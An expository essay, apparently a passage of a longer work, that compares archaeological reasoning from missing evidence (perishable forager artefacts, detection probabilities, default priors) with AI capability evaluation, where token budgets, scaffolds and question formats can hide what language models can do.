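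Varying the conditions works better than adding attempts. If evaluators divide 300 attempts equally among three scaffolds, each with its own 30% chance of a block, d rises from 0.67 to 0.83 and the probability of the capacity falls to 0.15 instead of 0.25. The scaffolds need to differ in whatever might cause a block, though. Three scaffolds with the same limit on answer length may fail together, just as three caves in the same valley may have the same soil.

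### The dispute over missing ornaments

*Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* (Stibbard-Hawkes, 2025) describes how often archaeologists argue from absence. Mithen thought that people who made art and symbols in perishable materials would probably have used bone and stone too. Klein places the appearance of fully developed language at 50,000–40,000 years ago, partly because most sites from the preceding African Middle Stone Age lack even disputed symbolic objects.

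Kelly, Mackie and Kandel provisionally assume that a population capable of symbolic activities that leave no trace would also take part in activities that do. They accept that many prehistoric societies had the capacity but left few symbolic objects. Coolidge, Wynn and Overmann dismissed the objection to arguing from absence as "too strict", a standard that would make unreasonable demands on archaeologists. The argument from ivory carving to enhanced working memory depends on their being right to dismiss it.

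Stibbard-Hawkes replies that such arguments commit the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Even if people who carve ivory figures have sophisticated minds, it doesn't follow that people who carve none lack such minds. Anthropologists can easily see the problem in living foragers, because some fully modern groups would leave very little lasting evidence of their symbolic lives.

Stibbard-Hawkes is right that, logically, an empty record cannot prove a capacity was absent unless d is exactly 1. But Coolidge, Wynn and Overmann are also right to reject a complete ban on inferring absence from an empty record, because such a record is some evidence of absence whenever d is above zero. In a commentary published with Stibbard-Hawkes's article, Liu and Stout describe the quarrel with Kelly's group as a disagreement about probabilities rather than a logical fallacy. Stibbard-Hawkes's reply to the commentators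 also endorses a probabilistic approach, so the remaining dispute is mostly about the size of d.

The best argument for a high d is that archaeologists have looked at many groups over a very long time. Suppose a capable group had a 5% chance of leaving an ornament for archaeologists to find. With a hundred independent groups, the chance that at least one did so would be 99.4%. Mithen, Klein and Kelly's group would then be right to expect durable signs. But ancient groups were not independent, because neighbours learned from each other. A tradition of making ornaments from feathers and seeds could have lasted for many generations across a whole region. In that case, a hundred groups might count as only a few independent ones.

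The record from before 50,000 years ago includes perforated shell beads from North Africa that are at least 142,000 years old. Klein's argument is that such finds are rare, but the formula covers only the case where investigators find none. Blessing, another commentator, argues that rarity has no bearing on capacity, since a single symbolic object would show that its makers could produce one. Rarity is still some evidence of how often people used the capacity.

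An increase in finds is evidence of a change in minds only if the chance that capable people would leave findable traces stayed about the same. Kelly's group argues that decay cannot explain the rapid increase in symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago. That argument addresses whether objects survived, but people may also have had new reasons to make them. Ben-Oren, Hovers and colleagues suggest in their commentary that symbols may have become more useful as populations became more connected, because symbols helped large groups hold together.

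### When an empty record is informative

Sterelny, who admits to having argued too readily from absence of evidence, gives an example where such an argument seems sound. Between about 1 million and 800,000 years ago, large-brained hominins were making handaxes with increasing skill, but archaeologists have found no hafted tools (tools with handles) from this period. Sterelny infers that these hominins didn't regularly make them and, more tentatively, that they lacked the capacity to.

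Sterelny's points are all reasons to think that d is high. Archaeologists have found stone tools from the period across many regions and habitats, so their evidence covers more than a small part of hominin life. Handles give a tool mechanical advantage and keep the user at a safer distance, so they would have been worth the extra work almost anywhere. Even foragers in the Australian Western Desert, who need a light and simple toolkit, use hafted tools. Many hafted tools also have stone parts that last and that archaeologists can recognise.

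The absence of early shell ornaments is harder to interpret. Archaeologists have sampled coastal South Africa reasonably well for the period between about 150,000 and 100,000 years ago, when people there may have lived in fairly dense networks. Later people in the region used shells as signals. Sterelny thinks the earlier people could still have had material symbols. At most, the lack of shell ornaments suggests that they didn't use symbols for the purposes that shells suit best, such as signalling identity to people outside their immediate circle. Even this conclusion is less secure than the one about handles, because symbols can take many more forms than cutting tools can.

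Stibbard-Hawkes accepts that hafted tools would leave traces but adds the condition that people with the capacity must be reasonably likely to use it. For example, worked ochre (a mineral pigment) lasts well, so if a well-excavated site has none, its inhabitants probably didn't use much. But they may have known how to use it and had no need to. In that case, d is high for the behaviour and low for the capacity.

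Such favourable cases may be unusual. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, objects that scientists of the deep past often appeal to absence even though they seldom have high expectations of finding anything. On Brewer's "Pragmatic View", such appeals are justified because they help researchers investigate related hypotheses. This seems compatible with the formula. A failed search for beads is weak evidence if d is low, but it gives archaeologists a reason to test whether the local soil dissolves shell, and the result improves their estimate of d.

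### What to assume before looking

When the detection probability d is low, the conclusion depends mostly on the prior p. The table shows the probability that a capacity is present after a search finds nothing, for three values of p and three of d.

| Prior, p | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

Two archaeologists may start with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 that a capacity was present. If a poor search finds nothing, they will still disagree almost as much as before. If the search was thorough, the first will be nearly certain that the capacity was absent, and the second will be undecided.

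Researchers often make this choice by adopting a default null, an assumption that stands until evidence overturns it. Stibbard-Hawkes argues that most work on ancient minds relies on a "primitive null", under which past people lacked sophisticated minds unless an artefact shows otherwise. In the formula, this is a low p. When archaeologists in Zambia reported wooden structures about 476,000 years old, for example, the lead researcher said he would never have thought hominins before *Homo sapiens* could plan such a thing.

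Stibbard-Hawkes concedes that the primitive null has some support, because our last common ancestor with chimpanzees was probably more like other apes than like us. But new finds have overturned such assumptions many times. Stibbard-Hawkes therefore proposes the opposite default, which is to assume that all members of at least the genus *Homo* had capacities comparable to ours until someone proves otherwise, and describes this as a heuristic rather than a conjecture about the past.

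Irurtzun objects that no artefact could show that a species lacked a capacity, so researchers who assume its presence could never find out that they were wrong. This objection is too strong, given Irurtzun's own argument that absence can be evidence. In the table, a thorough search that finds nothing lowers even a prior of 0.9 to 0.47. Still, only empty searches could correct the modern default, whereas a single good find can correct the primitive one. Irurtzun ultimately recommends only that researchers be less confident that extinct species lacked a capacity, not that they assume the species had it.

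Bedetti and Allen (2025), in *Advancing paleoanthropology beyond default nulls*, would rather base any starting assumption on the evidence about the particular species than use a general default. They ask why modern minds should begin exactly where *Homo* does, when the record shows brain size and the range of behaviour increasing steadily from the earliest members of the genus onwards. They compare the dispute to one about animal minds, where the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished "romantic" hypotheses, which credit animals with a lot, from "killjoy" ones, which credit them with little. In research on animal minds, the choice of default influences which experiments researchers run.

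Other commentators look for a middle position. Milks, who studies early wooden weapons, asks for at least an agnostic null, which corresponds to a p of about 0.5. Kuleshova and colleagues distinguish biological readiness for language from actual use of it. They would assume that extinct hominins had the readiness, because biological change is slow and related species probably shared it. They would then use all the evidence to estimate how far each species used language. This distinction is useful because p can be high for a capacity and low for the behaviour.

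The advice to fit the prior to the particular case suits AI evaluation well. Readers who conclude that a new model lacks an ability because evaluators found no sign of it are using the equivalent of the primitive null. Such a low p is hard to justify for a model whose predecessor nearly succeeded. Evaluators usually have better grounds than palaeoanthropologists for choosing p, because they know how earlier models performed and can often test them again. If the old model regularly passed a task and the new one fails it a hundred times, they should suspect a fault in the test before concluding that the ability has disappeared.

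The default assumption can also affect how hard people look. If everyone assumes that a model is incapable until a test shows otherwise, a weak test that finds nothing looks as reassuring as a thorough one. A developer who wants to release the model then has little reason to pay for the thorough test. Archaeologists, by contrast, have an incentive to look hard, because finds that give complex behaviour an earlier date attract disproportionate attention, as Stibbard-Hawkes observes.

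A cautious evaluator can sensibly choose safeguards as if every new model were dangerous until tests show that it is safe, but that caution is not a reason to set p high. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being candid rather than conservative about probabilities. An evaluator can estimate p honestly and still demand a very low final probability where the possible harm is great.

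### Why the earliest find is usually late

Missing traces also affect dates. If archaeologists find only a small share of the beads people made, they are unlikely to find one of the first. A correctly dated bead cannot be older than the practice of making beads, so the oldest known bead can make the practice seem younger than it is, but not older.

Suppose archaeologists recover, on average, one bead for every 5,000 years of the practice, scattered at random through time. The average gap between the start of the practice and the earliest find is then 5,000 years. The gap has a 5% chance of exceeding 15,000 years, which is the rule of three again, applied to time instead of attempts. The real gap is probably longer, because few people would have taken up the practice at first, leaving fewer beads.

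Digging in more places can therefore change a date considerably. The perforated shells from southern Africa are about 70,000–80,000 years old, but those from the eastern Mediterranean go back about 120,000 years, and those from North Africa at least 142,000. Someone who knew only the southern African sites would have dated the practice to little more than half its known age.

There is also a delay between having a capacity and using it. Ben-Oren and colleagues point out that many supposed signs of modern minds appear in isolated cases long before they become common. After the wooden structures in Zambia, their next example of building is a Neanderthal construction in France from about 176,000 years ago, followed by another long gap until after 50,000 years ago. They think people may have invented such things and lost them again, perhaps because the inventions weren't useful enough at the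 time. If so, the capacity would predate the practice, which would itself predate the earliest find.

An earliest find can also be too early, if researchers have misdated or misinterpreted it. Hand stencils and dots in caves in northern Spain may be more than 64,800 years old, which would probably make Neanderthals the artists, but other researchers dispute the age. A dating error that makes an object seem older also makes it more likely to rank as the oldest, so the oldest item in any collection deserves extra checking.

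In AI evaluation, the first recorded success on a task likewise shows only that some model could do it by that date, and models may have been able to do it earlier. If the developer has kept an older model and it passes with the newer scaffold, the ability dates back at least to when that model was trained.

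## What decay removes from the archaeological record

How much an empty site reveals about its inhabitants depends on how many of their belongings could have lasted. Archaeologists seldom know this, because they have the remains but no list of what people owned. Stibbard-Hawkes took recent peoples whose belongings ethnographers had listed almost completely and worked out what would remain after a very long time in the ground.

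### Three peoples and their belongings

The study covers three African peoples who lived mainly by hunting and gathering when ethnographers listed their artefacts. The Hadza live in savannah bushland in Tanzania, the G//ana in similar bushland in Botswana (the slashes stand for a click sound), and the Mbuti in the Congolese rainforest. All three have complex languages, myths, rituals and music, so any archaeological test that implies they lack modern minds is wrong. The lists contain 256 types of artefact: 90 Hadza, 97 Mbuti and 69 G//ana.

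Stibbard-Hawkes broke these down into 362 components and classified each material by whether it would normally leave a lasting trace. Wood, bark, seeds, rope, fur and wax counted as perishable, while stone, bone, metal, plastic and eggshell counted as durable. An artefact counted as durable if it had at least one durable component. It counted as symbolic if a stranger could have taken it as evidence of symbolism, for instance an ornament, a toy, a musical instrument or a decorated tool. Stibbard-Hawkes decided doubtful cases against the study's thesis, so horn counted as durable even though its outer sheath rots, and a child's practice bow counted as symbolic.

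All three peoples got iron, glass and plastic from their neighbours, and about 82% of artefacts with traded parts had a durable component. Nobody had these materials in the Stone Age, so the probabilities below exclude every artefact with a traded part. The brackets give 90% credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true value with 90% probability under the statistical model.

| People | Probability that an artefact type has a durable part | Probability for symbolic types |
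|---|---|---|
| Mbuti | 0.08 (0.03–0.13) | 0.06 (0.01–0.11) |
| Hadza | 0.17 (0.10–0.25) | 0.13 (0.04–0.22) |
| G//ana | 0.24 (0.15–0.34) | 0.34 (0.11–0.56) |

The Mbuti rank lowest largely because a rainforest has many useful plants, and the ranking does not reflect any difference in intelligence. In the model, plant materials make up 84% of the Mbuti's untraded components, compared with 56% for the Hadza and 45% for the G//ana.

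In a commentary on the study, Sterelny concludes that symbolic objects are particularly likely to decay, but the study's data don't establish this. Symbolic types of object were slightly less likely than other types to have a durable part among the Mbuti (0.06 against 0.10) and the Hadza (0.13 against 0.19). Among the G//ana they were more likely to have one (0.34 against 0.22), and the uncertainty intervals overlap in all three cases. The data show much more clearly that most objects decay, whether or not they are symbolic.

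Only seven symbolic types without traded parts contain anything durable. Four are G//ana: a headband, a waistband and a necklace, all made of ostrich-eggshell beads, and a dancing rattle containing bits of eggshell that an archaeologist would hardly recognise as human work. The Hadza have two, beads of baboon knuckle bone and beads of ostrich eggshell, though they no longer use eggshell. The seventh is a Mbuti ritual horn, usually made of wood but sometimes of ivory or antelope horn. A settlement typically has only one, and the Mbuti alter the ivory or antelope horn so little that an excavator might take it for an ordinary animal part.

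A rule that required unmistakable symbolic objects as evidence of modern humans would therefore probably exclude the Mbuti. It would also exclude the Hadza and G//ana if they had made all their beads from perishable materials. This is quite possible, since the Hadza have traditionally made beads from twigs, tubers and acacia pods, and the Mbuti thread seeds onto strings.

Other supposed signs of modern minds would help little. Ethnographers have watched the Hadza for more than a century without recording anyone painting on rock, and none of the three peoples carve figurines from bone. The Hadza and Mbuti sometimes leave a dead person in a hut and pull the hut down over the body. When the Hadza bury someone, they may turn the body towards a high mountain or the sunset, but the grave is shallow and unmarked.

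### From a type of object to a whole people

The figure of 0.06 for the Mbuti applies to a typical entry in a list of artefact types. It is not the detection probability, d, for the Mbuti as a people, which could be much higher or lower for several reasons.

A group needs only one durable type of symbolic object to leave evidence of symbolism. If a group makes 20 types of symbolic object, and each type has an independent 6% chance of containing something durable, the chance that at least one type contains something durable is 1 − 0.94^20, or about 71%.

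The study also did not count how many objects of each type people made. An eggshell necklace and a ritual horn each count as one entry, but a broken necklace can scatter dozens of beads, while a whole settlement may own a single horn. Over many camps and years, the G//ana might be almost certain to leave recognisable ornaments and the Mbuti almost certain not to, which is a much larger difference than the gap between 0.34 and 0.06 suggests.

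On the other hand, the study's figures do not allow for acid soil, or for objects that excavators miss or fail to recognise.

Leaving out traded goods creates another problem, because they may have replaced durable local ones. An eggshell bead takes several steps, five tools and a lot of time to make, so people who can get glass beads have good reason to stop making eggshell ones. Stibbard-Hawkes examined the 24 symbolic types with durable traded parts and asked what people would have used instead. Metal had mostly replaced stone and bone in practical tools, but the alternatives for symbolic objects were usually perishable, such as leather bracelets and wooden bells. This answer is weakest for beads, since 9 of the 15 Hadza types among the 24 contain glass. Without glass, the Hadza might have used acacia pods or gone back to eggshell, and we cannot tell which from the lists.

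### Why clothes seem younger than hammers

Some kinds of object were much more likely than others to have a durable part. The next table gives the probabilities for selected functions, again excluding traded goods.

| Function | Mbuti | Hadza | G//ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and protection | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Storage and transport | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Foraging | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
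| Ritual and adornment | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Cooking and eating | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Making other things | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

A model that included function predicted the data substantially better than one that did not, although many of the intervals are wide. Clothing almost never lasted, while tools for making other things, such as hammers and anvils, were more likely to last than almost anything else. Even so, most types of these tools had no durable part.

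This bias can reverse the apparent order of inventions. Suppose people invented hammers and cloaks at the same time and made equal numbers of them, but a hammer was 30 times as likely to survive. If archaeologists find one hammer for every 5,000 years of use, they will find one cloak for every 150,000. On average, the earliest hammer found will date from 5,000 years after the invention, and the earliest cloak from 150,000 years after. A reader of the record would conclude that people made tools long before they thought of clothes.

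Stone tools for butchery and food preparation appear in the record long before art and ornaments. The tools may have come first, but the order of the finds is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Perishable technologies are also more likely to "flicker", the archaeologists Scerri and Will's term for appearing in the record, disappearing and then reappearing. People may have used such a technology throughout, with only a few examples surviving by chance.

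The high figures for Hadza and G//ana ornaments come mainly from ostrich eggshell. Stibbard-Hawkes infers that when ornaments suddenly appear in a region, people may only have changed materials, for instance from seeds to shell. Ostriches live in a limited range, and neither bead-making nor the thread it requires is an obvious invention. A single community could easily change materials and so appear to have just started making ornaments. The same explanation could cover a whole continent only if many communities made the change or one new fashion spread among them.

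People who often move camp have reason to prefer materials lighter than stone and bone, so the record may also be biased toward settled groups. The three lists cannot be used to test this, because all three peoples traditionally moved often.

Falk's commentary applies the argument to the roughly three million years of hominin evolution before the oldest stone tools, which she calls the Botanic Age. Great apes weave branches into a sleeping nest every evening. As hominins began to walk upright, their babies lost the grasping feet that let young apes cling to their mothers. Mothers needed another way to carry them, and Falk proposes that they wove slings, which was plausibly within their skill. Slings made from plants would have rotted completely, so their absence from the record is almost no evidence against the idea, and the case for it has to rest on anatomy and comparisons with living apes.

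### Wood and string that survived

Perishable materials survive where conditions prevent decay, as in oxygen-free waterlogged ground, permafrost or deserts. A few finds from such places have changed what archaeologists believe about whole periods.

In 2023, Barham and colleagues reported a 476,000-year-old structure from Kalambo Falls, Zambia. It consists of two logs, one resting across the other, that somebody fitted together by cutting a notch. Stibbard-Hawkes observes that many living foragers do not routinely build anything with comparable joinery, so its absence at other sites is weak evidence about the people who lived there.

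A single find can also be evidence of how common a practice was, because so few excavated sites could have preserved traces of it. Suppose excavators had dug only five sites of that age where a wooden structure could have survived. If people built such structures at 1% of their sites, the chance of finding even one would be about 5%. The discovery would suggest that people built them at more than 1% of sites. But this reasoning assumes that the preserved sites are typical. If people built platforms mainly to keep their feet dry, they would have built them on the wet ground that preserves wood.

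Wooden spears and throwing sticks from Schöningen in Germany are among the oldest known weapons. They were once dated to about 400,000 years ago, but newer estimates are 300,000 years or less. Their makers were late *Homo heidelbergensis* or early Neanderthals. Close study has shown that the makers worked the wood in several stages and understood its properties and how a thrown weapon flies, though Milks, who has worked on the finds, notes that the weapons can look like just sharpened sticks. If the wood had rotted, archaeologists would have had only stone and bone from which to judge these people's hunting equipment.

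Milks also warns against judging hunters' skill by the number of parts in their weapons. Among the BaYaka, foragers in the Congo Basin, learning to hunt with a spear begins in early childhood and takes adults time and effort to teach, but this training leaves no trace on the spear. Even when spears survive, they can be misinterpreted. In 1911 a writer on Tasmania took the lack of stone points on Aboriginal spears as a sign that their makers did not have modern minds.

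The evidence for Neanderthal string is much smaller. In 2020 Hardy and colleagues described a fragment of twisted plant fibre about 6 millimetres long, stuck to a stone tool from a rock shelter in France. String matters because people need it to make nets, bags, strings of beads and much else. Stibbard-Hawkes points out that museums still show Neanderthals with unkempt hair and hardly any clothes, though they had cutting tools and could make cord. But Barceló-Coblijn, another commentator, argues that such tiny remnants can hardly support conclusions about complex thought in the way that nets, baskets or repeated geometric patterns can. This seems right, because the fragment shows that somebody could twist fibres into cord but not what they did with it.

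### Are recent foragers a fair model?

Protzko objects to any use of recent foragers as a guide to early *Homo sapiens*. He thinks researchers assume the two are alike because both are called "hunter-gatherers", without showing that they are. Over the past 200,000 years, most human groups explored new lands, took up farming or built cities. Today's foragers are a small, self-selected remainder, and those who leave for the towns drop out of the data. Protzko adds that recent foragers differ from early humans in the behaviors at issue, since early humans painted caves, carved figurines and buried their dead with goods.

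The objection does not weaken the study's main claim. Mithen and others thought it unlikely that people with symbolic lives would fail to express them in bone and stone. The Mbuti are very nearly a counterexample, and a counterexample does not have to be typical. For the same reason, it does not matter that the study covers only three peoples from one continent.

Protzko's objection matters much more to anyone who wants to apply the numbers to other populations. An archaeologist who applied 0.06 or 0.34 to people in South Africa 100,000 years ago would be assuming that they chose materials much as the Mbuti or the G//ana do. That kind of assumption is risky even among recent peoples, since the second figure is nearly six times the first.

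His comparison also relies on a biased sample of early humans. Researchers know that some early people painted caves and carved ivory because those works survived. Early groups that decorated bark cloth instead would be missing from the comparison. Recent foragers could therefore differ from the known early artists and still resemble many other people of that time.

Other commentators complain that the study attacks a position few people still hold. Liu and Stout say archaeologists have spent more than two decades criticising the idea of behavioural modernity, a label for the behaviours once taken to mark fully modern minds. They would rather study how people produced and used particular kinds of object. As an example, they cite work by Tylén and colleagues on engravings from Blombos Cave and Diepkloof, another South African site. Over 30,000 years, the designs became more noticeable and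 easier to remember and copy. This is evidence that people used them to communicate, and it doesn't depend on anything missing from the record.

### Longer periods and more sites

The difference in scale is a more serious problem for the study. Its lists cover at most 80 years, whereas a single archaeological site may span millennia, and archaeologists can compare sites across continents. A people without durable ornaments in one century may invent some in the next. Sergiou and Gabora argue in their commentary that a tendency to keep reinventing symbolic culture distinguishes humans, and that this tendency still needs an evolutionary explanation. If they are right, a long and widespread absence could be good evidence even though an absence at any one site is not.

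Stibbard-Hawkes raised this possibility in the original article and concedes that the three lists cannot settle it. The reply in that article relies on evidence from Australia and its neighbouring islands, where modern humans have lived continuously for at least 50,000 years. Well-preserved early symbolic objects are scarcer there than in Europe. Archaeologists of the region attribute this mainly to decay, and to Aboriginal people having made ornaments from perishable materials.

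Australia is a good test because nobody doubts that the first Australians had modern minds. They must have crossed the sea to get there, even at the lowest sea levels. If the archaeology of a whole continent can look sparse for tens of thousands of years, then long periods and many sites do not guarantee a high d. The record is not empty, though. Archaeologists have been finding more evidence of ochre, shells carried over long distances and possibly ancient art, as we would expect if people who keep reinventing symbolic objects eventually leave some behind.

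The Australian case therefore supports the middle position that time and numbers raise the probability of detection, but more slowly than a count of years or sites would suggest, because neighbouring groups are not independent. Stibbard-Hawkes estimates survival probabilities, and critics such as Liu and Stout recommend reasoning in probabilities, so both sides could in principle agree on what to measure. They would need to know how often groups switch from perishable to durable ornaments, which the three lists are too short to show.

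### How archaeologists correct for decay

Archaeologists can correct for decay by testing a criterion on people whose abilities are already known. If a proposed sign of modern minds would not appear in the surviving remains of the Mbuti, its absence elsewhere cannot be strong evidence of a simpler mind. The three lists allow a first calibration, and counts of what people throw away would allow a better one. In 1991, O'Connell, Hawkes and Blurton Jones published an analysis of refuse at individual sites, and Stibbard-Hawkes acknowledges that lists of artefact types cannot match that level of detail. With such counts, an archaeologist could estimate how many durable symbolic objects a camp leaves each year, and from that the chance of finding one in an excavation of a given size. AI evaluators can calibrate a test more directly by giving it to a model known to have the ability and measuring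 how often the test detects it.

Another method is to compare sites, or layers within a site, where the same materials have survived. Irurtzun recommends looking for objects made of the same material as the missing ones. If a layer contains plenty of ostrich eggshell from meals but no eggshell beads, decay cannot be the reason, and the absence is good evidence that people did not make such beads there. If the layer contains no eggshell at all, the absence of beads is nearly worthless as evidence. The method works one material at a time, so plentiful eggshell gives no information about beads made from seeds.

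Archaeologists also model loss over time, most simply by assuming that a constant fraction of the surviving objects disappears each year. Suppose that half of them disappear every 20,000 years. A quarter of the objects from 40,000 years ago would then survive, but only a sixteenth of those from 80,000 years ago. If people had made equal numbers at both dates, archaeologists would find four times as many from 40,000 years ago. If they found ten times as many, decay would account for a factor of four, and the remaining factor of 2.5 would need another explanation, such as more people, more ornaments per person or more digging at younger sites. Kelly, Mackie and Kandel's argument about symbolic objects after 45,000 years ago concerns this remainder.

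The rate of loss changes as deposits age. Surovell and colleagues (2009) compared volcanic deposits on land with the record of eruptions in Greenland ice, where far less is lost. They found that deposits on land disappear fastest when they are young, probably because those that survive the first few thousand years tend to be in protected places. An archaeologist who applied the loss rate of young deposits to every period would overestimate how much had vanished from the oldest periods.

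A correction of this sort multiplies the number of surviving objects. If three beads survive and the model's survival rate is 1 in 50, the best estimate is that there were originally about 150. But if none survive, the estimate is zero, whether people made no beads or made thousands out of seeds.

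## What a test setup hides in a language model

In AI evaluation, test conditions hide far more of a model's abilities than decay of evidence does. Evaluators can measure how much one condition hides by relaxing it, rerunning the test and counting the extra successes.

### How long the model may work

The token budget is one of the easiest conditions to change. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when models get far more tokens than usual. Most of the team work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Their main experiment ran six models, released by Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations)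 and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). The team also reused results from two hacking tests, which brought the total to 12 models.

All six models in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold. Each attempt at a task was limited to between 5 million and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and up to 100 million on the hacking tests. When the text in a model's working memory grew too long, the model summarised its earlier work and carried on. It could also reconsider and resubmit its answer up to 999 times, but the attempt ended early if it kept giving essentially the same answer. Each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback on whether each answer was right and five without.

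The team reported the results as cumulative success curves, which show the share of attempts that have produced a correct answer within a given number of tokens. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task. One succeeds after 200,000 tokens, another after 3 million, and the other three never do. The curve stays at zero up to 200,000 tokens, then at 20% up to 3 million, and at 40% after that. An ordinary benchmark score gives the height of the curve at a single token budget.

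This curve can never fall, because an attempt counts as a success once it produces a correct answer, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. It measures whether the model could produce a correct answer at all, which suits a study of capacity but overstates how well the model would perform for users who see only its final answer. When the team counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates dropped on most of the benchmarks.

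The table shows the models' average gain when the budget rose from the top of the usual range to the study's maximum. Because some budgets rose far more than others, the last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, assuming that each such increase raises scores by the same amount.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
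|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gains on TerminalBench and HealthBench have different explanations. On HealthBench, the models hardly improved with more than 600 times the usual token budget, so a shortage of tokens was not limiting them. On TerminalBench, the budget rose by little more than a third, and 1.3 points is a large gain for that increase. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit.

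The two large gains are uncertain, with margins of error of 10 or 11 points either way, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when they were not. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, since an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked, but less so for open questions in expert fields, where there may be no one who can confirm a guess.

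### What a flat curve shows

One of the hacking tests has 71 exercises in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. All ten models that took it were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The study counts a model as still improving if its success rate is rising by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. The scores are therefore lower bounds on what the models could achieve with more tokens.

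A plateau is harder to interpret. The other hacking test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Two of the five models that took it stopped improving before they reached the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had apparently done as much as it could. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, had completed most of the attack and had little left to gain.

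Even a plateau at a low score shows only that more tokens did not help in that setup. When models got no feedback on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, between 92% and 100% of attempts ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and very few used up the budget. A model stuck like this may do better with a fresh start, just as an excavator who reaches bedrock in one trench may still find something in another.

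McFadyen and colleagues tested this by comparing one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate rose from 42% to 61%. On HealthBench, where success meant scoring above the median, it rose from 50% to 78%, although longer attempts had barely helped. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, it rose by only about 3 points. These figures count a set of ten attempts as successful if any one succeeds, so a user would need a way to pick out the good answer.

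A fixed token budget can hide more ability in newer models than in older ones. If an old model solves 30% of tasks with either 1 million or 10 million tokens, and a new one solves 40% with 1 million and 60% with 10 million, an evaluator who stops at 1 million sees a lead of 10 points instead of 30. Similarly, on FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving with more tokens. Across the benchmarks, newer models did better mainly because they could solve harder tasks, and do so more reliably, and harder tasks may take more tokens.

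A small budget can also have the opposite effect and favor newer models, because on four of the six benchmarks in this part of the analysis they used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. Evaluators can find out which effect is stronger only by running older and newer models over the same range of budgets. Published results often leave out the budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on the five main benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

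A poor scaffold, like a small budget, can hold back every attempt. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. Contrary to the prediction Starace made before testing, stronger models did not depend less on their scaffolds. At the harder of two levels, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, varied by 28 points between scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's varied by only 6.

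The 28-point difference excludes attempts that a software fault interrupted. If those attempts count as failures, the difference halves to 14 points, because the fault mostly affected the two scaffolds that suited Opus better. An evaluator who missed the fault would have thought the scaffold mattered half as much as it did. The size of the effect is also uncertain because Starace tested the models with their reasoning modes off, and the simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two.

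### Obstacles in the question and in the network

Millière and Rathkopf call such obstacles auxiliary factors, meaning conditions that make a system fail a test but are not part of the ability the test is meant to measure. They distinguish three kinds in language models.

Test-time computational bottlenecks limit how much computation a model does before it answers. A small token budget is one example, but a bottleneck can exist even when the model writes nothing down. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can refine its internal state repeatedly before it produces a word. In one test sentence, somebody putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of refinement, the model rated "jars" as more likely than "glow sticks" to be the thing that was too big. After more rounds, it rated "glow sticks", the correct answer, as more likely.

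Mechanistic interference occurs when one process inside the network disrupts another that would have solved the problem. In the small addition network, for example, memorised answers lowered test scores. Zhong and colleagues found that even a fully trained network can contain several methods for the same task, so a crude method may interfere with a general one.

Auxiliary task demands are things a test requires of a model beyond the capacity it is meant to measure. They are easy to overlook because what is trivial for people may be difficult for a language model. Evaluators may also give people help that they don't give models. Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received only the test sentences. When Lampinen gave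 models a few worked examples, the models did as well as people or better.

### Knowledge that a model's answers do not show

Evaluators can test some abilities without asking the model a question, which avoids the demands a question adds. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. An evaluator can therefore check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "Every child has studied" than to "Every child have studied". Evaluators can also show the model both sentences and ask which is better English. Hu and Frank compared the two methods and found that models often did better when tested by probability. Millière and Rathkopf agree with them that the question adds an auxiliary demand, because a model can keep track of grammar without being able to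 give explicit judgements about it.

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, made the same comparison in 101 languages, using more than 121,000 pairs of sentences. One model they tested was Meta's Llama 3, in a version with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) that had been further trained as an assistant. It gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability 79% of the time, but chose it only 57% of the time when asked. Guessing would have scored 50%, so an evaluator who saw only the answers might have concluded that the model knew very little grammar.

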